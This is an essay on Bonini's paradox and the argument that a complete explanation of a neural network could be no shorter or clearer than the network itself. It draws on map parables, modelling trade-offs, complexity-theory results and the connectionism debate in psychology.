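# Bonini's paradox and the objection that a complete explanation of a neural network is the network itself

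## What do Bonini's paradox and the map as large as its territory say?

Bonini's paradox is that the more complete a model of a complex system is, the harder it is to understand, until a complete model is as hard to understand as the system itself. It is named after Charles Bonini, later a professor at Stanford's business school, who as a doctoral student wrote a computer simulation of a company and then could not fully explain why the simulated company behaved as it did. People who build simulations quote the paradox as a warning against adding too much detail. Critics of research into artificial neural networks have used it to make a bigger claim, that an explanation faithful to everything a network does would be as large and as opaque as the network. Some older jokes about maps also bear on that claim, though they make a slightly different point from Bonini's simulation.

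### Bonini's simulated firm

Bonini's dissertation was published as *Simulation of information and decision systems in the firm* (1963). He wrote it at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where the future organisation theorist William Starbuck was a fellow student. In his memoir *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World* (2004), Starbuck recalls that many people at the business school thought administration lacked a scientific basis and meant to supply one with mathematics and computers. Computers had a clear advantage over algebra because equations usually become unsolvable once they contain abrupt branches and curves that bend both ways, whereas a program that contains them still runs.

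Bonini's firm was imaginary, but he took its rules from economics and the behavioural sciences. According to Mazel (1975), in *The Role of Computer Simulation in Corporate Management*, the simulation had separate sub-models for manufacturing, industrial engineering, accounting and sales. The decision rules covered prices, budgets, slack in the organisation and an "index of pressure", which measured how hard-pressed a unit was.

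Taken one at a time, the rules are easy. Fricks (1967), in *Structural Problems in Organization Theory*, wrote out the one that the firm's executive committee follows every quarter. The committee begins by forecasting next quarter's profit:

profit forecast = total sales forecast − (estimated unit cost × units sold this quarter, summed over all products) − administrative expenses − sales commissions

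The target is the average profit of several past quarters. If the forecast reaches the target, the committee publishes the plan and resets its index of pressure to the starting value. If the forecast falls short, the committee raises the index one step, makes the next adjustment on a fixed list, and recomputes the forecast. The list begins with these adjustments, in order: trim the standard costs of two manufacturing departments, raise the sales forecast for products that sold worse than in the previous quarter, cut the prices of the two products with the highest margins, and lower the target itself. The committee then works through the remaining departments and products in much the same way until the forecast reaches the target.

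Anyone could do this with pencil and paper. Fricks chose the model partly because he found the relationships among its parts "readily ascertained". Yet Bonini admitted, in a passage Starbuck quotes, "We cannot explain completely the reasons why the firm behaves in a specific fashion." He could not trace a pattern of behaviour through the whole firm or pinpoint the mechanism that caused it.

Fricks and Bonini are both right. The committee's decisions reach the other units as sales quotas, revised costs, new prices and a company-wide index of pressure. The units respond, and the results come back a quarter later as sales and profits, which also feed into the average used as the next target. After a few simulated years, a dip in profit has causes in every department and in many earlier quarters.

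Bonini could still experiment. He varied eight factors, each with two settings: a steady market against an erratic one, for example, or a sales force that knows the state of the inventory against one that doesn't. Eight two-way switches give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. He ran 64 of them, each for 108 periods, or nine years of company life. So he could report that flipping a switch changed the outcome, without being able to give the route by which it did. Mazel thought even the reported outcomes questionable, because 64 runs looked thin and because averages over nine years are a poor guide to short-term effects. (The complaint about the runs may be unfair. Statisticians often run a planned quarter of such a grid, and 64 is exactly a quarter.)

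Bonini's model was small. A real company has far more people and products than the model's handful of departments and rules could represent, and Fricks calls the model simpler than General Motors. It was hard to understand because its parts acted on one another, and a model can have that problem while it is still much smaller than its target.

The difficulty also varied between parts of the model. Fricks pointed out that a table of every possible input and its output would completely describe the executive committee, but he rejected the idea because the table would not reveal the mechanism. He instead described the committee as a goal-seeker that keeps revising the plan until the forecast meets the target. That description is short and correct, and a reader learns more from it than from the table. But it covers only one committee within the firm that Bonini was complaining about.

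### Who named the paradox, and in what words

Starbuck named the problem Bonini's paradox because, he says, he first came across it in Bonini's dissertation. Starbuck had tried to simulate a business firm himself and had given up.

It is less clear when the name first appeared in print. The commonly quoted version has two sentences. One is that a model of a complex system becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. The other, introduced by "alternatively", is that as a model grows more realistic, it becomes just as difficult to understand as the processes it represents. Writers tend to credit this version to Dutton and Starbuck (1971), in *Computer simulation of human behavior*, a 700-page anthology, but they also cite a handbook chapter that Starbuck published alone in 1976. The earlier date is plausible. Starbuck and John Dutton had spent six years trying to simulate the behaviour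 of one factory scheduler, and in a separate history of the field Dutton and Starbuck (1971), in *Computer Simulation Models of Human Behavior*, classified 2,034 simulation studies, so they had seen many models that nobody could follow. In his memoir, however, Starbuck doesn't say when or where the name was first used, and he gives only the sentence about realism as his own wording, so the two-sentence version and its 1971 date deserve more caution than they usually get.

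The "alternatively" is also misleading, because the two sentences make different claims. The sentence about completeness means that a model gets harder to understand each time it is made more complete. The sentence about realism means that the model ends up as hard to understand as the system itself. The difficulty could rise at every step and still level off well below that of the system, or it could reach that level after falling for a while. Before 1846, astronomers' model of the solar system couldn't explain why Uranus strayed from its predicted path. Adding Neptune made the model more complete and the motion of Uranus easier to understand. Detail that supplies a missing cause can help, so "more complete, less understandable" is at best a tendency.

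Even if a realistic model is as hard to understand as its target, it may be much easier to experiment on. Starbuck recalls that Bonini could generate many years of decisions in a short time and vary the simulated firm's rules and environment at will, which nobody can do with a real company.

Starbuck cites studies which found that to understand a computer program, people need to reason both forward, from the assumptions to their consequences, and backward, from an observed behaviour to the assumptions responsible for it. A simulation does the forward part automatically, but Bonini was stuck on the backward part. Having the program record every calculation helps less than expected, because somebody still has to explain the complete record. Starbuck notes that a typical simulation takes so many microscopic steps that analysing the record becomes a serious problem in itself.

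Bonini's paradox and the map as large as its territory both illustrate a trade-off. Modellers want completeness and understandability, but past some point more of one means less of the other. This is not a paradox in the logician's sense, where acceptable premises lead to a contradiction. It seems contradictory only if one assumes both that models exist to give understanding and that the most complete model is always the best. Without the second assumption, the right amount of detail depends on what the model is for. One still has to examine the particular system to find out which level of detail, if any, makes a model both complete enough to be useful and simple enough to understand.

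### Maps as large as the country

Lewis Carroll described the extreme case seventy years before Bonini. In *Sylvie and Bruno Concluded* (1893), a foreign visitor called Mein Herr says his countrymen learned map-making from the English and took it further. They went beyond six yards to the mile, then a hundred yards, and finally made a map on the scale of a mile to the mile. They have never unfolded it, because the farmers objected that it would shut out the sunlight. They now use the country itself as its own map, which Mein Herr says "does nearly as well".

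The first joke is that the map is too big to use, as the farmers object. The second, using the country as its own map, is funny because a traveller wants something that leaves most of the country out, and a perfect copy gives him nothing he didn't already have by standing there.

In *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*, the supplementary essay to *The World and the Individual* (1899), the American philosopher Josiah Royce used a map as an example of a single purpose that demands infinitely many things for its full expression. The purpose is to draw an exact map of England, in England. Suppose someone levels a patch of ground there and draws the map on it. The patch is part of England, so the map has to show the patch and the map drawn on it. That smaller map has to show the patch again, and so on without end. At a scale of one to a thousand, each copy is a thousandth as wide as the one that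 contains it.

Royce's regress arises, whatever the map's size, because the map lies inside the territory it depicts and must be exact without limit. If the map were outside that territory, or if its detail had a limit, the regress would stop. The regress is therefore a poor model for most explanations, which are separate from the things they explain. It would matter for a system that had to contain a complete description of itself.

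Jorge Luis Borges recalled in 1939 that he had come across Royce's map around 1921 in a book by Bertrand Russell. His story "On Exactitude in Science" (1946) is a single paragraph that he passed off as an extract from a seventeenth-century travel book. In an unnamed empire, the cartographers become so exact that only a map the size of the empire will satisfy them, and they make one. Carroll's map was never opened, but this project succeeds completely, and later generations still find the map useless and leave it to the weather.

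People who quote these stories against a scientific programme sometimes read too much into them. A map on the scale of a mile to the mile need not be complete, since it could show only the roads. Size and detail go together on paper because ink lines have a minimum width and the reader has to spread out the sheet. A map on a screen can hold an enormous amount of detail, and its user can search for a street and look only at that. Bonini found that a model can be too hard for its maker to understand without being large. The map stories are about bulk and redundancy, while his simulation was about interaction, so evidence for one difficulty is not evidence for the other.

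### The same thought in science

In 1942 the French poet Paul Valéry expressed the dilemma by saying that what is simple is always false and what is not simple is unusable. Both claims are too strong, since plenty of simple statements are true and plenty of complicated ones are in daily use. His second claim is also about whether people can use complicated ideas, not whether they can understand them. An engineer may rely on a simulation that no one understands, and a historian may understand an account that has no use.

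In 1945 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the idea to physical models, in which one object or animal stands in for another. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, quote their line, a favourite in this literature: "The best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat." Another cat is a very good stand-in, but the same cat is a perfect match only because it is no longer a model. Da Pelo and colleagues, who are concerned with computer models of human thought, read the remark as a reason to build stand-ins rather than replicas. They pair it with the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's 1979 observation that with no restrictions on what counts as a model of the mind, any program with the right outputs will do, while with every possible restriction the modeller has to reproduce a whole human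 being. In their view, the modeller's work is to choose the level of description at which a model has to match what it represents.

The population biologist Richard Levins made the most careful version of the argument in "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology" (1966). He considered a brute-force approach to ecology, in which a mathematical model mirrors all the complexity of nature one for one. He objected that such a model would have too many parameters to measure, that its equations would be beyond the capacity of computers, and that its results would mean nothing to us anyway. An often-quoted sentence attributed to him runs these objections together, but it is a paraphrase, and Levins lists them separately. The separation matters because better instruments help with the first objection and faster computers with the second, but neither helps when a correct answer means nothing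 to the person reading it, which is the problem Bonini had.

Levins concluded that a modeller cannot maximize generality, realism and precision at once and has to give something up. Someone managing a fishery can give up generality and make precise predictions about one stock of fish. The classic equations for predators and prey give up realism. Levins himself preferred to give up precision, using models that predict whether a quantity will rise or fall but not by how much. Because every such model is partly false, he advised building several with different simplifications and trusting the results on which they agree. Philosophers have debated the trade-off ever since, and Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that the three aims need not always conflict. Levins's trade-off is related to Bonini's but differs from it, because understandability is not one of the three aims. He did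 show that a scientist can regard every available model as partly false and still expect to learn from them.

### Neural networks and the aim of reverse engineering

A neural network is a mathematical function built from a great many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from units before it and computes one number of its own:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's set how much each of them counts, b is a fixed offset, and φ is some simple function such as "replace anything negative with zero". The w's and b's are the network's weights, which determine what it computes. Training starts from random weights and automatically adjusts them little by little, over a vast number of examples, so that the outputs get closer to the desired ones. A large language model has billions of weights or more. The results a are the activations,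 which differ for every input, while the weights stay the same.

Anyone who has a neural network's file can read every weight and record every activation. Levins thought measuring the parameters and solving the equations was hopeless in ecology, but both are routine for a neural network. The remaining difficulty is making sense of the result. In one respect researchers are worse off than Bonini, who wrote his rules himself and knew what each was for.

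Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out how a network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts. Its two basic concepts are the feature and the circuit. A feature is a property of the input or of the network's processing that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "there is a curved edge here". It usually corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is a pattern across many units, rather than to a single unit. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a particular piece of the network's behaviour. In a network that classifies photographs, for example, parts that respond to wheels and parts that respond to windows might feed into a part that responds to cars, and the weights connecting them would show how.

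Many researchers want only to explain one behaviour or find a particular fault. The most ambitious aim is complete reverse engineering, a term from software, where an engineer who has only a program's machine code tries to recover something like the readable source code. For a neural network, it would mean explaining everything the network does in terms of features and circuits. The objection to this aim is that such an explanation would be the network itself, or could not be much shorter, or would show that the large network had been unnecessary, or would be too large for anyone to understand.

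## How does the argument run when the system is a neural network?

Bonini's trouble was with a simulation, but nobody has to simulate a neural network in order to study it, because the network is already a program that anyone with the file can run. Here it is the explanation that threatens to grow too large. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, put the worry cautiously: explaining these systems will get harder, "perhaps intractably" so, as the models grow. The objection to complete reverse engineering is bolder, because better tools would not answer it. It runs like this:

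1. A complete explanation of a network must be faithful to everything the network does.
2. An explanation faithful to everything a large network does can't be much shorter than the network.
3. An explanation that long gives people no understanding of the network.
4. So a complete explanation of a large network gives people no understanding of it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Step 1 is close to a definition, although a lot depends on what "faithful" means. Step 2 is the claim about size, and step 3 is the claim about comprehension.

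Some critics believe the size claim because they hold the identity claim, that a perfectly faithful explanation of a network would be the network itself. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gave the best-known statement of this view. Others, usually thinking of language models, hold the redundancy claim, that nobody would have needed the large network if a short explanation existed.

Another argument is that the world is too messy to reduce to a few rules. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) start with tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games but takes only three rules to play without ever losing. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Recognising objects or holding a conversation should be even harder to capture in a short set of rules, because so much of what a person knows is arbitrary. Balloons come in rubber or foil,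 children and clowns hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, so a working model has to store each of them.

This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the result must be. Lillicrap and Kording suppose that people know about 30,000 categories of object, with certainly more than a few bytes of information about each and possibly megabytes. The total would be about a hundred kilobytes, the size of a short book, if each category took a few bytes, and 30 gigabytes if each took a megabyte.

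### Four claims that people run together

A network can be its own best explanation and still be simple enough to understand. For example, a network with three weights that adds two of its inputs and subtracts the third may well be its own best explanation, and a child could follow it.

The size claim is only about an explanation's length. A ten-volume commentary in ordinary language could be as long as a network's file of weights, but it would still be a different thing from the network, and a patient reader could learn from it. So the size claim doesn't establish the identity claim or the comprehension claim.

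The redundancy claim is a conditional. Someone could accept it, find a short explanation of a large network, and conclude that the company which trained the network had wasted its money. To reach the size claim, a critic has to add the premise that the large network was necessary. The comprehension claim is also conditional, in effect. It gives the consequence of having an explanation as large as the network, but doesn't establish whether explanations have to be that large.

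None of the four claims, then, entails all the others. The identity claim does seem to entail the size claim, since a thing can't be shorter than itself, but the same weights can be stored in more or less space. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) shrank Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, from 812 gigabytes to 551 without changing a single bit of its output. The standard format uses eight bits of each weight to record its rough magnitude, but only about 40 of the 256 possible values occur in practice. Zhang and colleagues gave the common values short codes, which removed about a third of the file without helping anyone understand the model better.

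AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a more extreme case because it learned by playing against itself. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that it used no human data, only the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. The resulting networks are large and play better than any person. In principle, a few pages of code and the starting value of a random-number generator would reproduce every weight exactly. That description is complete and far shorter than the network, but it gives no insight into why the network chooses one move over another.

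A critic can reply that a recipe for making a network doesn't explain how the network works. I think most people would agree, but the reply gives up the idea that length is what matters. (The trick doesn't carry over to language models, because their recipe would have to include all the text they were trained on.)

Refuting the size claim would therefore not be enough to vindicate complete reverse engineering. Some researchers hope that what remains after heavy compression will also be understandable to people. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls a version of this hope the "weak principle of explanatory optimism": if a model performs well, reducing it to its most important behaviour leaves mechanisms that people can understand. The paper labels this a conjecture, and none of its formal results depend on it.

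### Faithful to outputs, to steps or to weights

Consider a function of ten inputs, each of them 0 or 1. It outputs 1, for "yes", when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and otherwise it outputs 0. A small network can compute this with ten units in a middle layer. Every unit adds up the inputs, which gives the number of 1s, s. Each then subtracts its own fixed number, from 0 for the first unit to 9 for the last, and replaces anything negative with zero (the operation φ). The output unit combines the results with alternating signs:

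output = φ(s) − 2φ(s − 1) + 2φ(s − 2) − … − 2φ(s − 9)

With three 1s among the inputs, this comes to 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, so the answer is yes. With four, it comes to 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. The network has 121 weights, including the offsets, and at 16 bits each they take up 1,936 bits.

The ten middle units can be put in 3,628,800 different orders, and if their weights move with them, each order gives a different file that computes the same function. Doubling everything that goes into a unit and halving the weight that comes out of it also leaves the output unchanged. A description of the function can leave out these arbitrary choices, which a description of every weight has to include.

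Another network could get the same outputs without counting. It would check whether the first two inputs differ, then whether that result differs from the third input, and so on up to the tenth. "Output yes when an odd number of inputs are 1" is faithful to the outputs of both networks. "Count the 1s and then work out whether the count is odd" is faithful to the internal steps of the counting network but not to those of the pairwise one. Only a list of the weights can distinguish the counting network from its shuffled copies.

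Researchers use "faithful" for all of these. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to recover the probability of every output to any desired precision. They add that treating the internal values as extra outputs extends the definition to internal steps. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which splits a network's weights into simpler components, uses "faithfulness" to mean that the components add up to the original weights.

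Its successor, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), uses the word "faithful" more carefully. It takes apart a small language model with 67 million weights, and calls a set of components "parameter-faithful" if they sum to the weights. It calls the set "mechanistically faithful" if, on any given input, the components that matter are enough to compute the output, whichever of the others are left in. Parameter-faithfulness is easy to achieve because any arbitrary way of cutting up the weights has it, and Bushnaq and colleagues add a leftover component to make the sum exact. Mechanistic faithfulness is much harder, so during training they switch off the supposedly irrelevant components in whatever combinations most damage the network's behaviour.

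A network's weights determine its internal steps, and those steps determine its outputs, but different weights can produce the same steps, and different steps can produce the same outputs. So showing that the weights have no short description doesn't show that the function from inputs to outputs has none. But if the function has no short description, the weights can't have one either, because a short description of the weights would also be a short description of the function. The best evidence for the size claim would therefore be a result about functions.

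### Most functions have no short description

Ten inputs that are each 0 or 1 can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A table of a yes-or-no function of these inputs has one row for each combination. Each row can hold either answer, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ different functions. Listing a function's answers in row order describes it in 1,024 bits.

How many could have a shorter description? There is one string of zero bits, and there are two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. The number of strings shorter than 1,014 bits is

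1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹⁰¹³ = 2¹⁰¹⁴ − 1

Each string can describe at most one function, so the share of functions with a description under 1,014 bits is less than 2¹⁰¹⁴ / 2¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 1,024. Such a description is at least eleven bits shorter than the full table. Fewer than one function in 2⁵¹², a number with 155 digits, has a description less than half the length of the table.

The odd-number function is one of the exceptions. Its table has 1,024 rows like all the others, with 512 yeses scattered through it. But the sentence "say yes when an odd number of inputs are 1" is 42 characters long, or 336 bits at eight bits a character. That is about a third the length of the table, which is about half as long as the weights of the counting network.

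For this argument, the description can be in English as long as the language is settled in advance. It doesn't matter that the reader must already know what "odd" means. Someone could invent a language in which a single letter stands for a favourite function, but no language has enough short strings to describe more than a tiny fraction of functions.

Some functions fall between the odd-number rule and a random table because they follow a rule with exceptions. Naming one row of the table takes ten bits, so the odd-number rule with 20 exceptions needs somewhat more than 536 bits. With about 70 exceptions, writing out the rule and its exceptions takes at least as many bits as the table. Lillicrap and Kording expect Go and everyday knowledge to be like this, with a few rules that help a lot and many others that each help less but still matter.

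Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, bases a theory of explanation on this kind of counting, using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. Rao proves that a perfect explanation needs exactly as many bits as the function's Kolmogorov complexity. This is nearly true by definition, since Kolmogorov complexity already measures the shortest exact description. Rao summarizes the result as showing that no perfect explanation is simpler than "the model itself". That is correct if "the model" means the function, but wrong if it means the file of weights, since the counting network takes 1,936 bits and the sentence takes 336.

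Rao also claims, too strongly, that for nearly every random function, any description noticeably shorter than the table gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. A description that copies 600 of the 1,024 rows and answers "no" for the other 424 will get about half of those guesses right. It takes little more than 600 bits and is right about 79 per cent of the time. The counting argument applies to exact descriptions, and it weakens quickly once a reader accepts some errors.

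### Trained networks are not random functions

The counting argument proves that most functions have no short description, but it doesn't prove that trained networks compute such functions. It treats every function as equally likely, while training makes some functions more likely than others.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, using functions small enough to study thoroughly. With seven yes-or-no inputs, the table has 128 rows, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. Nearly all of them are complex. But when Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random a hundred million times, simple functions appeared far more often than they would if every function were equally likely.

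Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 rows and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training rows perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random would do no better than chance on the other rows. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. They also weakened the networks' bias toward simple functions by starting training from more widely spread weights, and those networks did worse on the simple targets.

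So a network that predicts well on cases it has never seen is probably not computing a typical function. The labels in real datasets also tend to be compressible. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets, such as the names of objects in photographs. For most of the datasets, the compressed labels were much shorter than a plain list, even counting the network and the decoding program. This would be practically impossible with random labels.

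I don't think this refutes the size claim, though, because "short" here means short compared with the table. A language model that accepts prompts of a hundred words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would have a table of about 10⁴⁷⁰ rows, and a file of 812 gigabytes is tiny compared with that. The size claim is about whether a description much shorter than the file would be enough, and neither the counting argument nor the evidence for simplicity can settle that.

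Suzuki and Wang try to close the gap with a theorem about systems that perform well in a complicated environment. Leaving out some small correction terms, it states that

−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of the explanation ≥ C(y|x)

where Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives to the correct output y for the input x, and C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. The reasoning is neat. Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can calculate the system's probabilities, and with those can write y in a code of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code together make up a program that produces y, and no such program can be shorter than the shortest one. If the shortest program for a reply takes 10,000 bits, and the system gives that reply a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰, the explanation needs roughly 8,000 bits.

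Suzuki and Wang conclude that good performance in a complex environment rules out an explanation that is both completely faithful and short. They assume that a long explanation can't be interpretable. They answer the objection that people can follow a long explanation if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, by arguing that a regular explanation always has a short equivalent.

But 8,000 bits is one kilobyte. A program can always contain the reply and print it, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the reply. A thousand-word reply is about six kilobytes of text, so for replies of that length the minimum the theorem sets for the explanation can't be much higher than that. Even if the theorem is correct, it is compatible with an essay-length complete explanation of a network that fills hundreds of gigabytes. Suzuki and Wang also concede that nobody can compute the complexity of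 a real environment in practice. They call it a "hypothesis" that no short program could handle language well, and support it by pointing out that text generation was poor until large models arrived.

### The map already exists

Unlike Borges's cartographers, who had to make their enormous map, a researcher studying a neural network has one from the start. The weights and the rules for running them are a complete, exact and inspectable description of what the network computes. Lillicrap and Kording accept that they have "a complete description" in this sense, but report that neither they nor anyone they know feels they grasp how such networks work.

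*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls the full record of the calculations that led to an output its "straightforward explanation." Judged against a list of the qualities a good explanation should have, the record does well on accuracy, precision and completeness. It does badly on simplicity, and it is too easy to vary because one can alter single parts of it. Starbuck had the same complaint about full records of simulations.

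When a brain study gives unclear results, neuroscientists can always blame a region that nobody recorded. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that researchers studying artificial networks lack this excuse, because they can observe and alter everything in the network, but that they may still fail to find a satisfying explanation. She thinks it reasonable to expect some description more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values, but she doesn't promise that it will be satisfying.

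Unlike the mapmakers in the stories, interpretability researchers start with an exact account of everything the network does, and this affects step 1 of the objection. If such an account is a complete explanation, the researchers had one before they began, and it was useless, just as the critics expect. But they want a description of the network that a person can think with. Lillicrap and Kording imagine an "intermediate language" for this purpose. Their demanding test is that someone who knew the language could write a powerful Go-playing network directly as code, without training one.

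## How was the objection used against neural networks as models of the mind and brain?

Lillicrap and Kording wrote for neuroscientists and joined an argument that psychologists had started almost thirty years earlier. In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the modelling of thought with neural networks instead of explicit rules. Their networks often had only dozens or hundreds of units and learned tasks such as pronouncing written English words. The network is the model here, as the simulated firm was for Bonini, and the mind is the system being modelled. Critics feared that psychologists were replacing one thing nobody understood with another.

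### Is a network that behaves like a person a theory?

In *Networks and Theories*, McCloskey (1991) argued that psychologists should not think of a connectionist network as a theory of cognition, or even as a simulation of one, though it might help them develop a theory. In an ordinary simulation, the programmer has a theory and writes it as a program. A connectionist chooses the general layout of a network and leaves the weights to training, so the network may imitate people very well before anyone can explain how.

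*Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science* (Green, 2001) gives an example from outside psychology. A historian records the political and economic conditions before a large number of uprisings, and trains a network to output what happened next, such as the fall of the government or a failed revolt. The network gets the cases right, including the French Revolution. But its internal units don't correspond to anything in history or political science, and the historian has learned nothing about why revolutions happen.

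The example illustrates McCloskey's point well, but it depends on the assumption that nobody can interpret the network's units. Suppose the historian looked inside and found a unit that became active only when bread was expensive and the army had gone unpaid. She would then have learned something from the network. Although having a network isn't the same as having a theory, people may still be able to get a theory out of one.

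According to Green, McCloskey compared networks to laboratory animals. Researchers run experiments on rats that they couldn't run on people, and they can do even more to a network because they know its exact structure. Green replies that results about rats can apply to people because the two share much of their physiology and evolutionary history, and that nothing comparable links people to networks. He adds that running a network isn't really an experiment, since the outcome follows mathematically from the set-up. That is true, but it was also true of Bonini's simulated firm, and Bonini still had to run the simulation to find out what would happen.

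Green's point about rats is harder to answer. In *Connectionism Reconsidered*, Berkeley gives the example of a pocket calculator, which he says multiplies by halving and doubling instead of by the method taught in school. To multiply 13 by 12, it would halve 13 repeatedly, dropping any remainders, to get 13, 6, 3, 1, and double 12 to get 12, 24, 48, 96. It would then add the doubled numbers paired with odd ones, which gives 12 + 48 + 96 = 156. The school method always gives the same answer, so taking the calculator apart would show how calculators multiply but nothing about how people do.

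A psychologist therefore has to explain the network and also show that people work the same way, whereas someone who studies a language model for its own sake only has to explain the network. So the connectionists' critics' demand for evidence that people work like the network doesn't apply to mechanistic interpretability, but their complaint that nobody can say how the network works does.

### How connectionists replied

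Mark Seidenberg, who with James McClelland had built a well-known network for reading words aloud, replied in 1993 by distinguishing descriptive theories from explanatory ones. Goldsmith (1998) quotes his reply in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*. A descriptive theory summarizes the data on a task and predicts new data. An explanatory theory derives the data from a few general concepts that researchers have independent reasons to accept. Goldsmith thinks critics such as Green were asking for a descriptive theory, with a part of the model for every part of the phenomenon, while connectionists were offering an explanatory one.

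The reading network is a good example. The traditional account gives readers two mechanisms, one that applies spelling rules to words like "mint" and one that looks up exceptions like "pint". Seidenberg and McClelland's network handles regular words, exceptions and made-up words with a single process and no internal dictionary. The claim that reading works this way is substantial, and scientists can state and test it without listing the weights. Goldsmith says critics are wrong to search the units and connections for the theory, because theories come from scientists rather than models.

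With this reply, connectionists gave up on a complete explanation and were content to know in broad outline why a network reads as it does. But the principle a researcher states may not be the real reason the network works, and the only way to find out is to examine the network.

People with deep dyslexia, which follows brain damage, make errors of meaning when they read aloud, such as "ocean" for "river", but they also make visual errors, such as "cot" for "cat". This combination is odd because one kind of error looks like trouble with meanings and the other like trouble with letters. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network to get from a word's letters to its meaning. When they damaged the network, it made both kinds of error. David Plaut and Shallice (1993) then varied the number of units, how they were connected, the training procedure and even the definition of the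 task. Goldsmith quotes Plaut's summary that the pattern of errors was "surprisingly insensitive" to these changes.

Plaut concluded that the versions had stable attractors in common. An attractor is a familiar pattern of activity that the units push one another toward, and each one stands for the meaning of a word. The process is like a ball rolling to the bottom of whichever hollow it starts in, where the letters fix the starting point and each hollow is a meaning. Words with similar meanings have neighbouring hollows, while words that look alike tend to start close together. Damage moves the edges of the hollows, so the ball sometimes ends up in a neighbouring one, which may be a similar meaning or the meaning of a similar-looking word. One kind of damage can therefore cause both kinds of error.

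That explanation takes a paragraph and covers networks with quite different weights. Nobody could have derived it from one network's weights alone, because it depends on what stayed the same when Plaut and Shallice changed the design. It also leaves out a great deal, so one still has to run a particular damaged network to learn how it will respond to the word "river".

In 1995, Berkeley, Michael Dawson and colleagues got closer to a full account by analysing the internal units of a network that judged whether simple logical arguments were valid. They found that it had developed "rules", many of them close to the ones in logic textbooks. Berkeley admits, however, that researchers still disagreed about how to establish what an internal unit detects, and he cites McCloskey on the difficulty.

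Dawson, a Canadian psychologist, has worked on this for decades. In *How Do Artificial Neural Networks Classify Musical Triads? A Case Study in Eluding Bonini's Paradox* (2023), Perez, Ma, Dawson and colleagues complain that cognitive scientists often use networks without looking inside them. To elude the paradox, they train networks to classify musical chords and then work out how the networks do it.

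This can reveal ideas that nobody built into the network. Dawson, in *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, found that his networks used formal properties of music very unlike those in standard music theory. Western theory has twelve notes, but the networks treated them as if there were only three or four. If notes four semitones apart count as the same, for instance, the twelve notes form four groups. These results show that the paradox can be avoided in small networks in a tidy domain, but not that it can be avoided in a model with billions of weights.

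### The case for explaining the training instead

Lillicrap and Kording were less hopeful about understanding a network by looking inside it, and they suggested that neuroscientists study something else. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Students on a deep-learning course come to understand the code well enough to change it and apply it to new problems, but nobody understands the weights in that way. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that people have so far needed a compact description for any meaningful understanding, though they allow that other intelligent beings might not.

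Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but any short list of rules for playing Go well leaves out too much. People have written instruction books on Go for a very long time without reducing the game to such a list.

Lillicrap and Kording attribute this partly to the number of possible games. Even if one counts only reasonably likely games, with 800 moves and 100 options for each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰. A rule that eliminates half of them still leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. But the number of possible games is a poor guide to the number of rules needed to play well. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and the number of possible games grows without limit as heaps are added. Yet a short rule published in 1901 wins from every position that can be won. If Go has no short set of rules for playing well, the reason must be something other than the number of possible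 games.

Lillicrap and Kording offer better evidence from networks for their argument that the world is too messy for short rules. By 2019, researchers had shrunk networks that classify ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, but could not readily get them below about 100,000 weights. Lillicrap and Kording say that people can't understand the shrunken networks either, and that even networks for recognising handwritten digits are hard to turn into something readable. They also cite an estimate that people store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. But 100,000 weights was only the best that compression methods had achieved, so a much shorter description might exist that nobody had found.

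Many neuroscientists hope for a middle level of description, like the one physicists have for gases. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure sum up what matters. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the atoms are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry effects from the animal's whole life. They accept that a rough middle-level model could help to predict eye movements, for example, but they rule out a compact model that works in the sense of recognising objects as well as a brain does. This is a demanding standard, since an explanation of how something works doesn't have to be able to do the same job.

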